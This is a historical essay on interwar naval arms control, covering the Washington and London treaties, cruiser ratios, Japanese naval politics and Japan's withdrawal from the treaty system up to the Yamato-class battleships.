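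The treaty created no inspectors and no body to hear complaints. Each party had to tell the others which ships it was replacing and when it authorised, laid down and completed the new ones. It also had to report each new ship's standard displacement, length, beam and draft. This was probably enough to verify the number of capital ships, since a battleship took years to build in a shipyard that foreign attachés and journalists could watch. Displacement was harder to check. An observer can estimate a ship's length from a distance, but not the thickness of its armour or the weight of its machinery, so the other parties largely had to trust the reported figure. In the foreword to Goldstein and Maurer's book, the historian Ernest May recalls that sceptics of nuclear arms control in the early Cold War cited the naval treaties as proof that agreements need strict enforcement.

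### Revision and exit

The treaty fixed its ratios for fifteen years, and Article XXI gave the parties a weak way to respond to change during that time. If a party thought that new circumstances had materially affected its naval security, it could call the others to a conference, but they could amend the treaty only by mutual agreement. The United States also had to arrange a conference on technical developments as soon as possible after the treaty's first eight years in force, which meant the second half of 1931 at the earliest. The treaty had no formula for adjusting the ceilings if one country's economy outgrew the others'.

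Under Article XXII, a party at war could suspend most of its obligations for the duration if it judged that the war affected its naval defence and notified the others. The others would then consult about temporary changes to the treaty, and if they could not agree, any of them could suspend its own obligations to the same extent. Even then, no party could turn a scrapped ship back into a warship or seize a ship it was building for another country.

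Under Article XXIII, the treaty would stay in force until at least 31 December 1936, and after that until two years after a party gave notice to end it. To end it on that date, a party had to give notice by the end of 1934, as Japan did. One party's notice ended the treaty for all five powers, which then had to meet in conference within a year of the notice.

The two years' notice gave the other parties time to design ships, order armour and vote money before the limits expired, so a country that left would gain little by surprise. Japan had a further reason to stay, because the treaty's freeze on fortifications would end with the ship limits. The Americans would then be free to build the base at Guam that Katō Tomosaburō had given up the 70% ratio to prevent. This deterred Japan only while its government valued the freeze more than the extra ships and believed that Congress would pay for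 the base.

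## Cruisers and the London Treaty of 1930

### The treaty cruiser

Cruisers were fast, lightly armoured warships that scouted for the battle fleet, escorted merchant ships and hunted enemy ones. At the time of the First World War most displaced between 6,000 and 7,500 tons, and British and American cruisers usually carried 6-inch guns. The Washington Treaty allowed cruisers of up to 10,000 tons with guns of up to 8 inches, and did not limit how many a navy could build.

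*Peace And Disarmament* (Fanning, 1994), a history of naval arms control between 1922 and 1933, describes how the negotiators arrived at those figures. France insisted on 90,000 tons of submarines, so Britain refused to limit cruisers and destroyers, its main defence against them. Hughes settled for a limit on each ship, and his naval advisers supplied the figures. American officers had admired Britain's Hawkins class, of 9,750 tons with 7.5-inch guns, and had been planning 10,000-ton cruisers since 1920.

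Almost every cruiser then afloat was below the limit, but navies soon built up to it as standard. An 8-inch shell weighed about 250 pounds and a 6-inch shell about 100, so no navy wanted a smaller cruiser to meet one of the new ones. The Americans also wanted large ships because they had few bases in the Pacific and asked for a range of 10,000 miles, along with a speed of 35 knots. Japan had bases nearby, so it could put more of the weight into guns and engines. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, quotes Asada's judgement that Japan led the world in heavy cruiser design and meant these ships to be "substitutes" for the battleships it could not have.

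A 10,000-ton cruiser could not combine long range, high speed, heavy guns and thick armour, so most designers gave up armour. In 1926 the Admiralty's controller thought that Britain's Kent and London classes had too many guns and too little protection around their magazines. In 1930 the American admiral Harry Yarnell told senators that the first eight American cruisers of this size had practically no armour.

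In 1923, Japan started four 10,000-ton cruisers and the British naval staff asked for seventeen. Congress authorised eight in December 1924 but voted no money for them, and the United States did not lay its first keel until October 1926. It was therefore the slowest to build, although it had the most money. By early 1930, the five navies had the following cruisers with 8-inch guns.

| | Built, building or ordered by early 1930 |
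|---|---|
| Britain and Australia | 15, plus 4 of the older Hawkins class with 7.5-inch guns |
| Japan | 12 (8 of 10,000 tons and 4 of 7,100) |
| United States | 8 built or building, and 15 more that Congress authorised in 1929 |
| France | 6 |
| Italy | 6 |

### Ships heavier than declared

Some of these ships weighed more than their owners said. Italy declared its Zara-class cruisers at 10,000 tons, but their armour belts were almost six inches thick and they weighed between 11,300 and 11,900 tons. In 1936 one of them, the Gorizia, had to enter a British dry dock at Gibraltar after an explosion, and the British discovered that she was well over the limit. Without the accident, they could have judged her weight only from her length and beam.

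Japan's Myōkō class, also declared at 10,000 tons, displaced about 11,000. The smaller Furutaka class displaced nearly 8,000 tons instead of the declared 7,100. Part of the excess came from poor control of weights during construction, so it doesn't prove that Japan planned to cheat from the start. But Japan kept using the lower figures. Its heavy cruiser ceiling in the London Treaty was 108,400 tons, exactly the total for eight ships of 10,000 tons and four of 7,100.

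If the twelve ships were on average a tenth heavier than declared, Japan had about 11,000 extra tons, the equivalent of one more large cruiser. Japan's fleet would then have had 66% of the tonnage of an accurately declared American fleet, rather than the 60% the treaty allowed. This six-point difference is more than half of the ten points the two navies had disputed in 1921. The extra weight added less fighting value than these figures suggest, since an overloaded ship sits lower in the water and loses speed.

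### Why the Geneva conference failed

In February 1927 President Coolidge invited the other four powers to a conference on limiting auxiliary vessels. France and Italy declined. Delegates from Britain, Japan and the United States met in Geneva from 20 June to 4 August without reaching an agreement.

The Americans proposed to extend the 5:5:3 ratio to cruisers, with 250,000 to 300,000 tons each for themselves and Britain and 150,000 to 180,000 for Japan. Each navy could use its allowance for 10,000-ton ships. The British wanted to apply the ratio only to large cruisers with 8-inch guns and to limit later cruisers to 7,500 tons and 6-inch guns. They also said they needed seventy cruisers, fifteen heavy and fifty-five light, and their figures for total tonnage came to 607,950.

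Admiral Jellicoe, who had commanded the British fleet at the Battle of Jutland, explained why Britain needed 70 cruisers. He said a battle fleet needed five cruisers for every three capital ships, so Britain's 15 capital ships required 25. That left 45 to protect trade. About 12 of those would be refuelling or under repair at any time, and the remaining 33 had to cover 80,000 miles of sea routes, or roughly 2,500 miles each.

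This sum doesn't show that Britain needed seventy cruisers. Jellicoe admitted that his cruisers could not keep raiders away from ports outside the Mediterranean, and Fanning points out that by this reasoning no number would have been enough. Winston Churchill, then in charge of the Treasury, had already told the cabinet that not every route needed a patrol.

Britain said it would accept parity, so the Americans could in principle have matched its seventy cruisers. But Coolidge wanted to save money, and Congress was unlikely to pay for so many ships. The American admirals also thought small cruisers suited Britain far better than the United States. Britain had bases around the world and dozens of merchant ships that could carry 6-inch guns in a war. If every new cruiser had 6-inch guns too, those merchant ships would be more useful.

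The Americans eventually said they would go no higher than 400,000 tons. Fifteen heavy cruisers would have used 150,000 tons, leaving the British about 4,500 tons for each of their fifty-five light cruisers. Some existing British cruisers were that small, but the British were proposing new ones of up to 7,500 tons.

Britain's government was also divided over parity. In 1926 Admiral Beatty, the head of the Royal Navy, had assured an American admiral that Britain accepted equality with the United States in every class of warship, but Churchill now opposed any treaty that granted it. The foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, warned that if the Americans built a large cruiser fleet, Japan would build more cruisers and Britain would have to follow. Britain's supposedly absolute need for cruisers therefore depended partly on how many other navies had.

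In July the British and Japanese delegates agreed on a compromise. Britain and the United States would each have 500,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers, and Japan would have 325,000, or 65% of that. Britain and the United States would each be limited to twelve heavy cruisers and Japan to eight. The Japanese government told its delegation to hold out for 70%, and the American delegates recommended rejection. The British cabinet called its own delegates home and insisted on 6-inch guns for light cruisers. Frank Schofield, an American admiral, had said that he would rather break up the conference than sacrifice national interests.

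American shipbuilders had also hired a lobbyist, William Shearer, who spent the summer in Geneva feeding anti-British stories to the press. Fanning thinks Shearer made little difference and that the lack of political will mattered more. Coolidge was on holiday in South Dakota and saw no reason to change his first offer, while Prime Minister Baldwin took little interest in the talks.

The American delegation in 1927 also had little to trade. In 1921 Hughes could offer to scrap fifteen unfinished capital ships, but the United States had so far started only two treaty cruisers. Churchill guessed that it would build slowly if Britain did. In 1929 Congress authorised fifteen more cruisers, which made that guess riskier and gave the next American negotiators something to give up.

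### The terms of 1930

By the summer of 1929 both governments had changed. Herbert Hoover had succeeded Coolidge, and Ramsay MacDonald led a Labour government that wanted to spend less on the navy. They worked out most of an Anglo-American agreement on cruisers before the five powers met in London in January 1930.

Britain accepted 339,000 tons of cruisers, which was 56% of its figure at Geneva and less than the 400,000 tons it had rejected there. The empire's sea routes were as long as before, so wanting seventy cruisers had evidently been a preference that a different government could change. This supports Hughes's refusal in 1921 to base a ratio on national needs.

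NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* reproduces the text the powers signed on 22 April 1930. The treaty set these ceilings for completed ships at the end of 1936. The percentages are calculated from the tonnages.

| | United States (tons) | British Commonwealth (tons) | Japan (tons) | Japan as a share of the United States | Japan as a share of Britain |
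|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers (guns above 6.1 inches) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60.2% | 73.8% |
| Light cruisers (guns of 6.1 inches or less) | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70.0% | 52.3% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70.3% | 70.3% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% | 100% |
| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 69.8% | 67.8% |

The Americans could have eighteen heavy cruisers, the British fifteen and the Japanese twelve. For each of its last three heavy cruisers, the United States could build 15,166 tons of light cruisers instead. If it gave up all three, its total cruiser tonnage would rise to 339,000, the same as Britain's. If it built them, it would have three more heavy cruisers than Britain but 15,500 fewer tons in total. The negotiators had in effect agreed that a ton of heavy cruiser was worth about one and a half tons of light cruiser.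 After arguing at Geneva about which type to allow, they let each side have more of the type it preferred.

The treaty limited destroyers to 1,850 tons and 5.1-inch guns. No more than 16% of a navy's destroyer tonnage could go into ships over 1,500 tons, a rule that the experts at Geneva had already worked out. Most submarines could not exceed 2,000 tons. A navy could move tonnage between light cruisers and destroyers, up to a tenth of the allowance for the class that received it.

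The treaty extended the holiday on building capital ships to the end of 1936, although France and Italy could still build some replacements that the Washington Treaty had allowed them. Britain gave up five capital ships, the United States three and Japan one. Each country could keep one of these, partly disarmed, for training. This left Britain and the United States with fifteen capital ships each and Japan with nine, a ratio of exactly 5:5:3.

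Navies again designed ships around the treaty's limits. The treaty exempted warships of 600 tons or less, and Italy, France and Japan designed torpedo boats to fit. Because the United States had opposed a separate size limit for light cruisers, the treaty set none, so a light cruiser could be as big as a heavy one if its guns were small enough. Japan gave its Mogami class fifteen 6.1-inch guns and declared the ships at 8,500 tons, though they came out at about 11,000. It later replaced the guns with 8-inch ones.

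### The escalator clause

France and Italy signed the treaty but did not accept limits on their auxiliary vessels, because Italy demanded parity and France refused it. Britain would not bind itself to a fixed number of cruisers and destroyers while two Mediterranean navies could build as they liked. Article 21, the escalator clause, dealt with this problem.

Under the treaty's escalator clause, Britain, the United States or Japan could exceed its tonnage limits if it decided that new warship construction by a country outside the three-power agreement had materially affected its security. It did not need consent from the other two, but it had to tell them how many tons it would add, in which class and why. They could then make a proportionate increase in the same class, which let them preserve the ratios without ending the treaty.

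A party could invoke the clause only in response to ships that outsiders built. It could not do so because a partner's economy was growing faster or because its own government had come to dislike the ratio. The wording was also unclear. The American navy secretary, Charles Adams, thought that if Britain added light cruisers, the United States could answer with heavy ones. Admiral William Pratt, a naval adviser at the conference, disagreed. The governments never settled the question. The powers wrote a broader clause into the next treaty and used it in 1938.

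### The American delay

According to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*, Japan's cabinet decided in November 1929 to demand 70% of American strength in auxiliary vessels overall, 70% in heavy cruisers, and 78,000 tons of submarines, the amount Japan already had. Japan came within 1,290 tons of the first demand, less than the weight of one large destroyer. The Americans refused the second, and the two delegations resolved the deadlock by agreeing on a timetable.

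The United States could complete fifteen heavy cruisers by 1935, but it could not finish the sixteenth before 1936, the seventeenth before 1937 or the eighteenth before 1938. Japan already had all twelve it was allowed built or building, so its strength relative to the United States depended on how many the Americans had finished.

| End of year | Most American heavy cruisers complete | Japan's heavy cruiser tonnage as a share of the American |
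|---|---|---|
| 1935 | 15 | 72% |
| 1936, when the treaty expires | 16 | 68% |
| 1937 | 17 | 64% |
| 1938 | 18 | 60% |

According to the U.S. Senate's *London Naval Treaty of 1930* (1930), an abstract of the hearings, Adams told senators that the delay was a compromise with Japan, which had been insisting on 70%. He added that the delay would also let American designers learn from the earlier ships. The United States kept its 10:6 ratio on paper, but Japan would have about 70% or more for nearly the whole life of the treaty.

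Japan could also see from the treaty's timetable when its position would get worse. Fearon argues that a state has most reason to act early when it can foresee its own decline. Japan could respond peacefully, however, because the parties had agreed to hold a new conference in 1935, where none of the 1930 terms would bind them.

### A fair bargain?

Japan's government had a strong case for the treaty. Japan could keep all twelve of its heavy cruisers and had parity in submarines. The United States had only eight heavy cruisers built or well under way, but Congress had authorised enough to bring the total to 23. Without a treaty, the United States could have built them all, leaving Japan's existing twelve at about 47% of American heavy cruiser tonnage. Japan could have built more as well, but Prime Minister Hamaguchi had come to office promising to cut spending, and the Depression had begun.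 The fortification freeze also remained in force, so an American fleet would have no major base near Japan.

The Japanese navy objected to how the tonnage was divided among kinds of ship. It regarded heavy cruisers as replacements for the battleships it lacked, and in this class Japan had again accepted 60% of the American tonnage. A 70% ratio would have given it 126,000 tons, 17,600 more than the treaty allowed. Japan could also build no more heavy cruisers while the Americans built ten. The overall ratio of almost 70% depended on parity in submarines, and without them Japan had 66% of the American tonnage.

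Parity in submarines was a loss for Japan, which had to give up 25,300 of its 78,000 tons. Japanese planners expected submarines and fast surface ships to sink part of the American fleet as it crossed the Pacific, before the main battle. The square-law calculation in the previous section suggests that those early losses could matter more than ten points in the ratio. On that reasoning, the cut in submarines weakened Japan more than the lack of one or two heavy cruisers. It attracted less anger, probably because it did not repeat the ratio that the navy had resented since 1922.

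American admirals disliked the treaty as well. In the U.S. Senate abstract, nineteen of the naval witnesses favoured 8-inch cruisers and thought the treaty gave them too few, while four favoured 6-inch cruisers. Nine said that the United States would not reach parity with Britain by the end of 1936, while four officials and officers said that it would. Complaints from both navies don't prove that the terms were fair, but they make it hard to believe the Fleet Faction's claim that the United States had won at Japan's expense.

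Overall, Japan got good terms for a country that could not win a building race. The navy's case against the treaty, like Katō Kanji's case in 1921, is stronger if war with the United States was coming anyway. Costlow notes that Japanese defence policy had adopted that assumption at about the time of the Washington Treaty.

### Who could decide the size of the navy

According to *Return to great power competition*, a study of the navy's public relations, the two naval factions had argued through the 1920s, at first partly through friendly journalists. While the Treaty Faction ran the Navy Ministry, Katō Kanji took command of the main fleet and drilled it hard to make up for its smaller size. By 1930 he was chief of the Naval General Staff, and the navy minister, Takarabe Takeshi, was in London as a delegate.

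Hamaguchi was standing in as navy minister when the cabinet met on 1 April to accept the compromise. The vice-minister, Yamanashi Katsunoshin, reported the navy's objections but had no vote. Hara had stood in for Katō Tomosaburō in the same way in 1921, but his cabinet had taken no comparable decision against the navy's advice.

Katō Kanji tried to take his protest directly to the emperor, which breached etiquette and also raised a constitutional question. Article 11 of Japan's constitution gave the emperor supreme command of the army and navy, which by custom he exercised on the advice of the military staffs, without the cabinet. Article 12 let him decide the size and organisation of the forces in peacetime, but the constitution did not say who should advise him on that.

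The Japanese cabinet treated the size of the fleet as a matter of budgets and diplomacy, and therefore for ministers to decide. The naval staff replied that the number of ships was inseparable from the plans for using them, so the cabinet had infringed the right of supreme command by overriding the chief of the naval staff. This argument was plausible as a description of naval planning, but as a constitutional rule it would have given a few officers a veto over any arms treaty and much of the budget.

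The opposition party, the Seiyūkai, sided with the navy. Its former leader, Hara, had hoped in 1921 that naval limitation would strengthen civilian control over the armed forces. In 1930 the party's leaders attacked the cabinet for exercising that control, because the issue might bring the government down.

Saionji Kinmochi, the last of the elder statesmen who advised the throne, supported Hamaguchi, as did much of the public. TIME reported that 15,000 people cheered the chief delegate, Wakatsuki Reijirō, when he landed at Kobe, and that the emperor sent him a cask of sake. Katō showed his opposition to the treaty by refusing to attend a farewell dinner for the American ambassador, TIME also reported. On 11 June the government removed him as chief of staff, but he became a member of the Supreme Military Council, which still had to give its opinion on the treaty.

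To win approval for the treaty, the cabinet promised that, if the economy allowed, it would pay for other naval forces to make up for the treaty's "defects". Even Katō's more moderate successor, Taniguchi Naomi, insisted that the cabinet keep this promise. The Privy Council gave way in late September, after what the Auckland Star's *Ratification* (1930) called "the bitterest conflict" between the cabinet and naval leaders. Japan ratified the treaty on 2 October.

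### The end of the Treaty Faction

On 14 November 1930 a right-wing nationalist shot Hamaguchi at Tokyo Station, accusing him of violating the emperor's right of command. Hamaguchi died of the wound the following August. His foreign minister, Shidehara Kijūrō, stood in for him and told parliament that the treaty must be satisfactory because the emperor had ratified it. This seemed to make the emperor responsible for a disputed policy, and Shidehara had to withdraw the remark and apologise, according to the caption to a photograph of the scene, Aflo Images' *Tokyo, Japan*.

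The violence continued after the government fell. In May 1932 young naval officers murdered another prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi, in an attempted coup. Inukai led the Seiyūkai, the party that had defended the naval staff two years earlier.

In 1933 and 1934 the navy minister, Ōsumi Mineo, who was close to the Fleet Faction, forced many of the Treaty Faction's leading officers into retirement. They included Yamanashi, who had taken the navy's objections to the cabinet and then accepted the cabinet's decision, and Hori Teikichi, who had been in the delegation at Geneva. Most of the officers he removed knew Britain or the United States firsthand. The Navy Ministry had restrained the General Staff since 1922, but after Ōsumi's purge few of the ministry's senior officers would argue for keeping the limits.

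## Japan's withdrawal, 1934 to 1936

### From Manchuria to the London talks

In September 1931, Japanese army officers in Manchuria, in north-eastern China, blew up a short stretch of railway, blamed Chinese troops and began to occupy the region. On 30 September the Council of the League of Nations noted Japan's statements that it would withdraw its soldiers and did not want territory, according to a chronology on ibiblio. But the army took all of Manchuria and set up a puppet state there. The League's assembly condemned the occupation in February 1933, and a month later Japan gave notice that it would leave the League. The historian Ian Nish, in a lecture published by University of London Press, treats this break as part of a longer isolation that followed the end of Japan's alliance with Britain in 1922.

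The occupation made the Americans less willing to change the naval limits, although it did not break them. They had accepted the ratio and the Pacific fortification freeze in 1922 as parts of a wider settlement for East Asia. Norman Davis, who led the American delegation in the naval talks of the 1930s, complained in 1936 that his country had given up a superior position in exchange for a pledge of political stability and had got extreme instability instead. Robert Pell of the State Department recorded the complaint in *Memorandum of Conversation*.

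Britain, the United States and Japan held talks in London from 17 October to 19 December 1934, according to the State Department, to prepare for the conference due in 1935. Before the talks began, the Japanese foreign minister, Hirota Kōki, told an American diplomat that the Washington Treaty should expire in 1936. He added that Japan had "no intention whatever" of building a navy equal to Britain's or America's, and hoped that no power would increase its total tonnage after 1 January 1937, according to *The Chargé in Japan (Neville) to the Secretary of State*. Such a freeze would have preserved whatever ratio existed on that day, which suited Japan as long as the Americans had not built all the ships the treaties allowed them.

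Hirota's representatives gave different accounts of how firm the decision was. Yamamoto Isoroku, the admiral who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, announced on his way through the United States that Japan would denounce the treaty. The ambassador in London, Matsudaira Tsuneo, then told the British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, not to take the announcement too literally, because Japan would denounce the treaty only if the talks failed. Simon told Davis, who reported it in *The Chairman of the American Delegation to the Preliminary Naval Conversations (Davis)*.

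### The common upper limit

Japan wanted to replace the ratios with a common upper limit, one tonnage for every navy. Davis told the Senate in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* (1936) that this meant changing 5-5-3 to either 5-5-5 or 3-3-3. The Japanese said they hoped for a limit low enough that they too would have to scrap ships. The effect on the Washington Treaty's ceilings for capital ships depends on the limit chosen, and the last row of the table is only an example of a low limit.

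| Common limit on capital ships (tons) | United States and British Empire, each | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| 525,000 | No change | Could add 210,000 (67%) |
| 315,000 | Lose 210,000 (40%) | No change |
| 250,000 | Lose 275,000 (52%) | Loses 65,000 (21%) |

The two treaties allowed Japan 763,050 tons, including aircraft carriers and auxiliary vessels, or 64% of the American total of 1,186,200. A common limit at Japan's level would have required the United States to give up 423,150 tons and Britain 438,650, while one at the American level would have let Japan add 423,150. President Roosevelt had ruled out any increase before the talks began, telling his delegation in published instructions that he would not submit to the Senate a treaty "calling for larger navies".

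Japan's delegates combined the limit with a plan to abolish or sharply reduce "offensive" ships. Admiral Nagano Osami, who led them at the 1935 conference, classed aircraft carriers, capital ships and heavy cruisers as offensive, and light cruisers, destroyers and submarines as defensive, according to a report in Papers Past, an archive of New Zealand newspapers. He argued that no country would have reason to feel threatened if no navy was larger than another and none had the ships to attack a distant coast. Hirota had similarly suggested to Neville that each navy should eventually be only strong enough to stop an attack on its own coast.

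Davis replied that equal fleets would not make countries equally secure. In his statement to the conference, sent home in *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*, he argued that equal security could only mean that each country was superior in its own waters, which depended on distance, bases, coastlines and overseas possessions as well as ships. If a country already protected by geography also had an equal navy, it would have far more than it needed for defence.

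Lanchester's square law gives a rough idea of the difference. Suppose the American and Japanese fleets each have a strength of 10, and the Americans lose 20% of theirs while crossing the Pacific. Japan then wins with √(10² − 8²) = 6 left. At the treaty ratio of 10:6, the Americans would win the same battle. Britain also needed ships in Europe. If it kept 4 of its 10 there, it could send 6 to Asia. That force would match Japan's fleet at the old ratio, but under a common limit it would face a fleet of 10 and lose.

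Crossing the Pacific would weaken a Japanese fleet attacking California as much as an American fleet attacking Japan, so the Japanese delegates were right that equal fleets would have left the American mainland safe. But the Americans and British also had to protect the Philippines, Guam, Hong Kong and their trade with China, which they could hardly have done against an equal Japanese fleet near its own bases. Davis's claim that the existing ratio gave everyone equal security was weaker, since at 10:6 the Americans could still win near Japan unless they lost much of their strength on the way.

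Davis did not accept the distinction between offensive and defensive ships either, since a ship could serve both purposes. The Japanese list also favored Japan. Without the three "offensive" classes, the treaty ceilings would have left Japan with 75% of American tonnage even before the common limit applied, and left the Americans with few ships able to win a battle on the far side of the Pacific.

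### What the governments said in private

Early in November 1934 Simon suggested a way for Japan to save face. The preamble of a new treaty would recognise the equal rights of all sovereign states, while its terms would fix each navy's maximum building programme at about the existing level, according to the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*. Davis was less sympathetic to the argument from prestige and reminded the Japanese that the American army was much smaller than theirs.

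Later that month, Simon told the Americans how Matsudaira had responded, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation in the Prime Minister's Office* (1934). The Japanese government still wanted a common upper limit, but Matsudaira was satisfied that Japan would never build up to it. He said that agreement on the principle of parity would make a tremendous difference in Japan. He did not think his government could accept contractually binding building programmes.

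Britain had offered to declare Japan equal while holding it to a binding limit below equality. Matsudaira wanted a binding right to equality, with only an informal assurance that Japan would not use it. Even if he was sincere, a later government could build the ships, and the other powers would already have agreed to it. This was a commitment problem of the kind Fearon describes, made worse by doubts about who controlled the Japanese navy. Joseph Grew, the American ambassador in Tokyo, warned in December that the armed forces were capable of overriding the government. He pointed to the army's conduct in Manchuria (Grew 1934, *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*).

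The British and Americans agreed that they could not accept parity but disagreed about tactics. The Americans wanted to end the talks without conceding anything, so that Japanese militarists could not present any concession as a victory. Robert Craigie of the British Foreign Office thought that an open Anglo-American front would weaken Japanese moderates, who could still argue for compromise as a way to avoid driving the other two powers together. The prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, believed that the Japanese mainly wanted to show the public at home that Yamamoto had stood his ground. He also suggested to Davis that the Washington treaty was already finished.

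Matsudaira also asked Simon whether Japan really had to denounce the treaty alone. Simon took this as a request for Britain to join in, and refused. Davis had heard that Matsudaira had asked the French the same question, also without success. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty in 1936. In his covering note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito repeated Japan's objection to ratios and denied that Japan intended any "naval aggrandisement". Hull (1934), in *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*, expressed regret but acknowledged that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty.

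Grew thought Japan would come back with a better offer. He believed that it was counting on the Americans never to build the ships the treaties allowed them, and that it would seek a compromise once they did. Japan's planned budget for 1935-1936 already gave about 47% to the army and navy. In June 1935 Admiral Kobayashi Seizō told the American naval attaché that Japan could not possibly compete in a building race, and Grew reported that several senior admirals hoped to moderate the demands of younger officers. Both groups were willing to delay a new treaty, the senior men because they hoped the younger ones would come to see the danger of a race, and the younger ones because they hoped Congress would not pay for American ships.

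### The walkout

The conference opened in London on 9 December 1935, with France and Italy also present. Hull's instructions in *The Secretary of State to the Chairman of the American Delegation* ruled out a common limit and any other treaty that would let Japan approach parity or even improve its existing ratio. If the five powers could not all agree, Davis could seek a treaty without Japan, provided it had an escape clause in case a country outside the treaty built too much.

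In January the Americans pressed for an early decision on the Japanese proposal, and the French and Italians indicated they would join in rejecting it. The Japanese navy wanted its delegation to leave at once. Hirota, who did not want Japan to be blamed for a complete break, told Grew on 13 January that he had won the argument and the delegation would stay, according to the telegrams summarised in the State Department's *List of Papers*. Grew thought the foreign and navy ministries disagreed about methods, not the goal. On 15 January Nagano presented the proposal again, every other delegation rejected it, and Japan withdrew.

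American officials disagreed about what Japan's departure meant. Davis disputed a senator's reported view that Japan had left to start a naval race, while the head of the State Department's Far Eastern division disputed Davis's more hopeful reading. In Britain, The Spectator's *Japan and the Naval Conference* (1936) predicted that the United States would build enough to keep at least its existing lead, so Japan would spend more without gaining relative strength. The British naval writer Hector Bywater, quoted in the New Zealand Herald's *NAVAL CRISIS* (1936), expected the Americans to have the world's greatest navy by 1942.

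### The treaty of March 1936

The other powers kept negotiating. Italy, under League sanctions for invading Ethiopia, stayed at the conference but declined to sign for political reasons. On 25 March 1936 the United States, France and Britain, with several of its dominions and India, signed the Second London Naval Treaty. It was to last until the end of 1942. Its text, reproduced in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, contains no ratios or ceilings on total tonnage. In a separate exchange of notes, Davis and the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, confirmed that their navies would remain equal.

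The new treaty limited the size and guns of individual ships:

| | Largest permitted ship (tons) | Largest permitted gun (inches) |
|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 35,000 | 14, with a condition |
| Aircraft carriers | 23,000 | 6.1 |
| New cruisers, before 1943 | 8,000 | 6.1 |
| Submarines | 2,000 | 5.1 |

The parties could not start building any capital ship between 10,000 and 17,500 tons before 1943. Together with the cruiser limit, this left a wide gap in the sizes they could build. The gap was meant to prevent another race like the one in 10,000-ton cruisers.

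Each party also had to announce its building programme in the first four months of each year. Before laying a keel, it had to send the other parties the ship's dimensions, speed, engine power and guns, and then wait four months. The Washington Treaty had imposed no such wait. The wait gave the others time to plan a response, but they still had no inspectors to check the figures.

Several clauses let the parties depart from these rules. Under Article 25, a party could exceed the limits as far as it thought its security required if a country outside the treaty authorised, built or bought a ship above them. It first had to explain its plans and consult the other parties for up to three months. Another clause let a party change its yearly programme if other circumstances affected its security, but not merely because another party had built many ships within the limits.

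Davis told the Senate that the looser treaty might prove more durable, because Japan had denounced the Washington Treaty for its rigidity. But Japan had objected to the ratio, and it did not return when the ratio was removed. The new treaty limited each ship to 35,000 tons but did not limit how many ships a country could build, so it did little to reassure a country worried about being outnumbered.

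### How the remaining limits failed

The earlier treaties stayed in force until the end of 1936. In their last weeks, Britain used the 1930 escalator clause to keep five old cruisers that it would otherwise have scrapped. Japan responded by keeping the Tsushima, an old cruiser of 3,120 tons, and Saito informed Washington of this. The clause preserved the ratio as intended, though the ratio was due to expire within days.

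The Pacific fortification freeze expired at the same time. Matsudaira had told Simon in 1934 that Japan would probably favour keeping it, and in 1936 Britain proposed renewing it separately. Davis opposed this because the freeze had been an American concession in a larger bargain that Japan had now left. But his military colleagues did not want to build the fortifications that its expiry would allow. According to Pell's record, General Stanley Embick said that the army considered the Philippines indefensible, and Admiral William Standley said that the United States was certainly not going to fortify Manila. The prospect of American bases therefore gave Japan little reason to remain in the Washington system.

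The 14-inch limit on capital ship guns failed next. It would apply only if every party to the Washington Treaty accepted it by 1 April 1937. Otherwise the maximum would be 16 inches. According to a message from the State Department, the British told Japan in January 1937 that the other main naval powers had agreed and that Japan risked being the only one to refuse. Japan replied that it opposed limiting the type of ship without limiting the number, as Hull (1937) reported in *The Secretary of State to the Minister in Switzerland (Wilson)*. Eden told Parliament that Japan formally refused on 27 March (Hansard, 1937).

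Matsudaira had given the same reason in November 1934, when he explained that Japan might have to remain free to choose its types of ship. If the Americans could always build more battleships, Japan's obvious way to compensate was to build larger ones. A limit on size alone would have prevented that.

Japan's refusal came after Britain had started building the first two King George V-class battleships, with 14-inch guns, in January 1937. Changing the design would have delayed them by about 18 months, so Britain kept the smaller guns. The Americans had time to wait and gave their two North Carolina-class ships 16-inch guns, although the ships' armour had been planned to resist only 14-inch shells.

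Japan also stopped sharing information. Late in 1936 its navy argued that publishing its plans would endanger national defence and draw the country into an expensive competition, according to a telegram printed by the State Department. Foreign naval attachés in Tokyo already expected Japan to build one or more battleships of up to 50,000 tons. By June 1937 Britain and Japan exchanged no naval information, the First Lord of the Admiralty told Parliament (Hansard, 1937).

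On 5 February 1938 Britain, the United States and France sent Japan notes asking about its naval building plans and requesting an answer by 20 February (contemporary reports, Papers Past). Members of Parliament were asking about rumoured Japanese ships of 43,000 tons (Hansard, 1938), and *Time* mentioned ships of 46,000 tons. On 12 February Japan refused to disclose its plans. It complained that the notes implied it was violating a treaty it had never signed, and said it was ready to discuss limits on total tonnage first (*DETAILS REFUSED*, Papers Past).

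Article 25 allowed the three powers to exceed the limits if an outsider authorised or built an oversized ship, but they could not prove that Japan had done so. American officials admitted in a State Department telegram that they had no completely convincing evidence, but argued that Japan's secrecy itself affected their security. Another State Department telegram records a French diplomat's warning of grave consequences for France if the others abandoned the 35,000-ton limit without proof. The British wanted a new maximum of about 42,000 tons, according to an FBI summary of diplomatic cables on The Black Vault, while the Americans preferred no maximum. On 30 June 1938 the three governments settled on 45,000 tons.

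Their suspicions were correct, but their figures were much too low. In November 1937 Japan had started building the Yamato, which would displace about 64,000 tons. The Second London Treaty's original battleship limit had lasted 27 months after the treaty was signed.

### What each side built

Japanese designers began work on the Yamato class in the autumn of 1934, while Yamamoto and Matsudaira were negotiating in London. Each ship would carry nine 18.1-inch guns, larger than those of any other battleship. The Japanese navy expected the Americans not to build ships of that size, because such ships would be too wide for the Panama Canal. Japan ordered two in its 1937 programme and two more in 1939. Only the Yamato and Musashi entered service as battleships. Japan completed the third hull as an aircraft carrier and abandoned the fourth.

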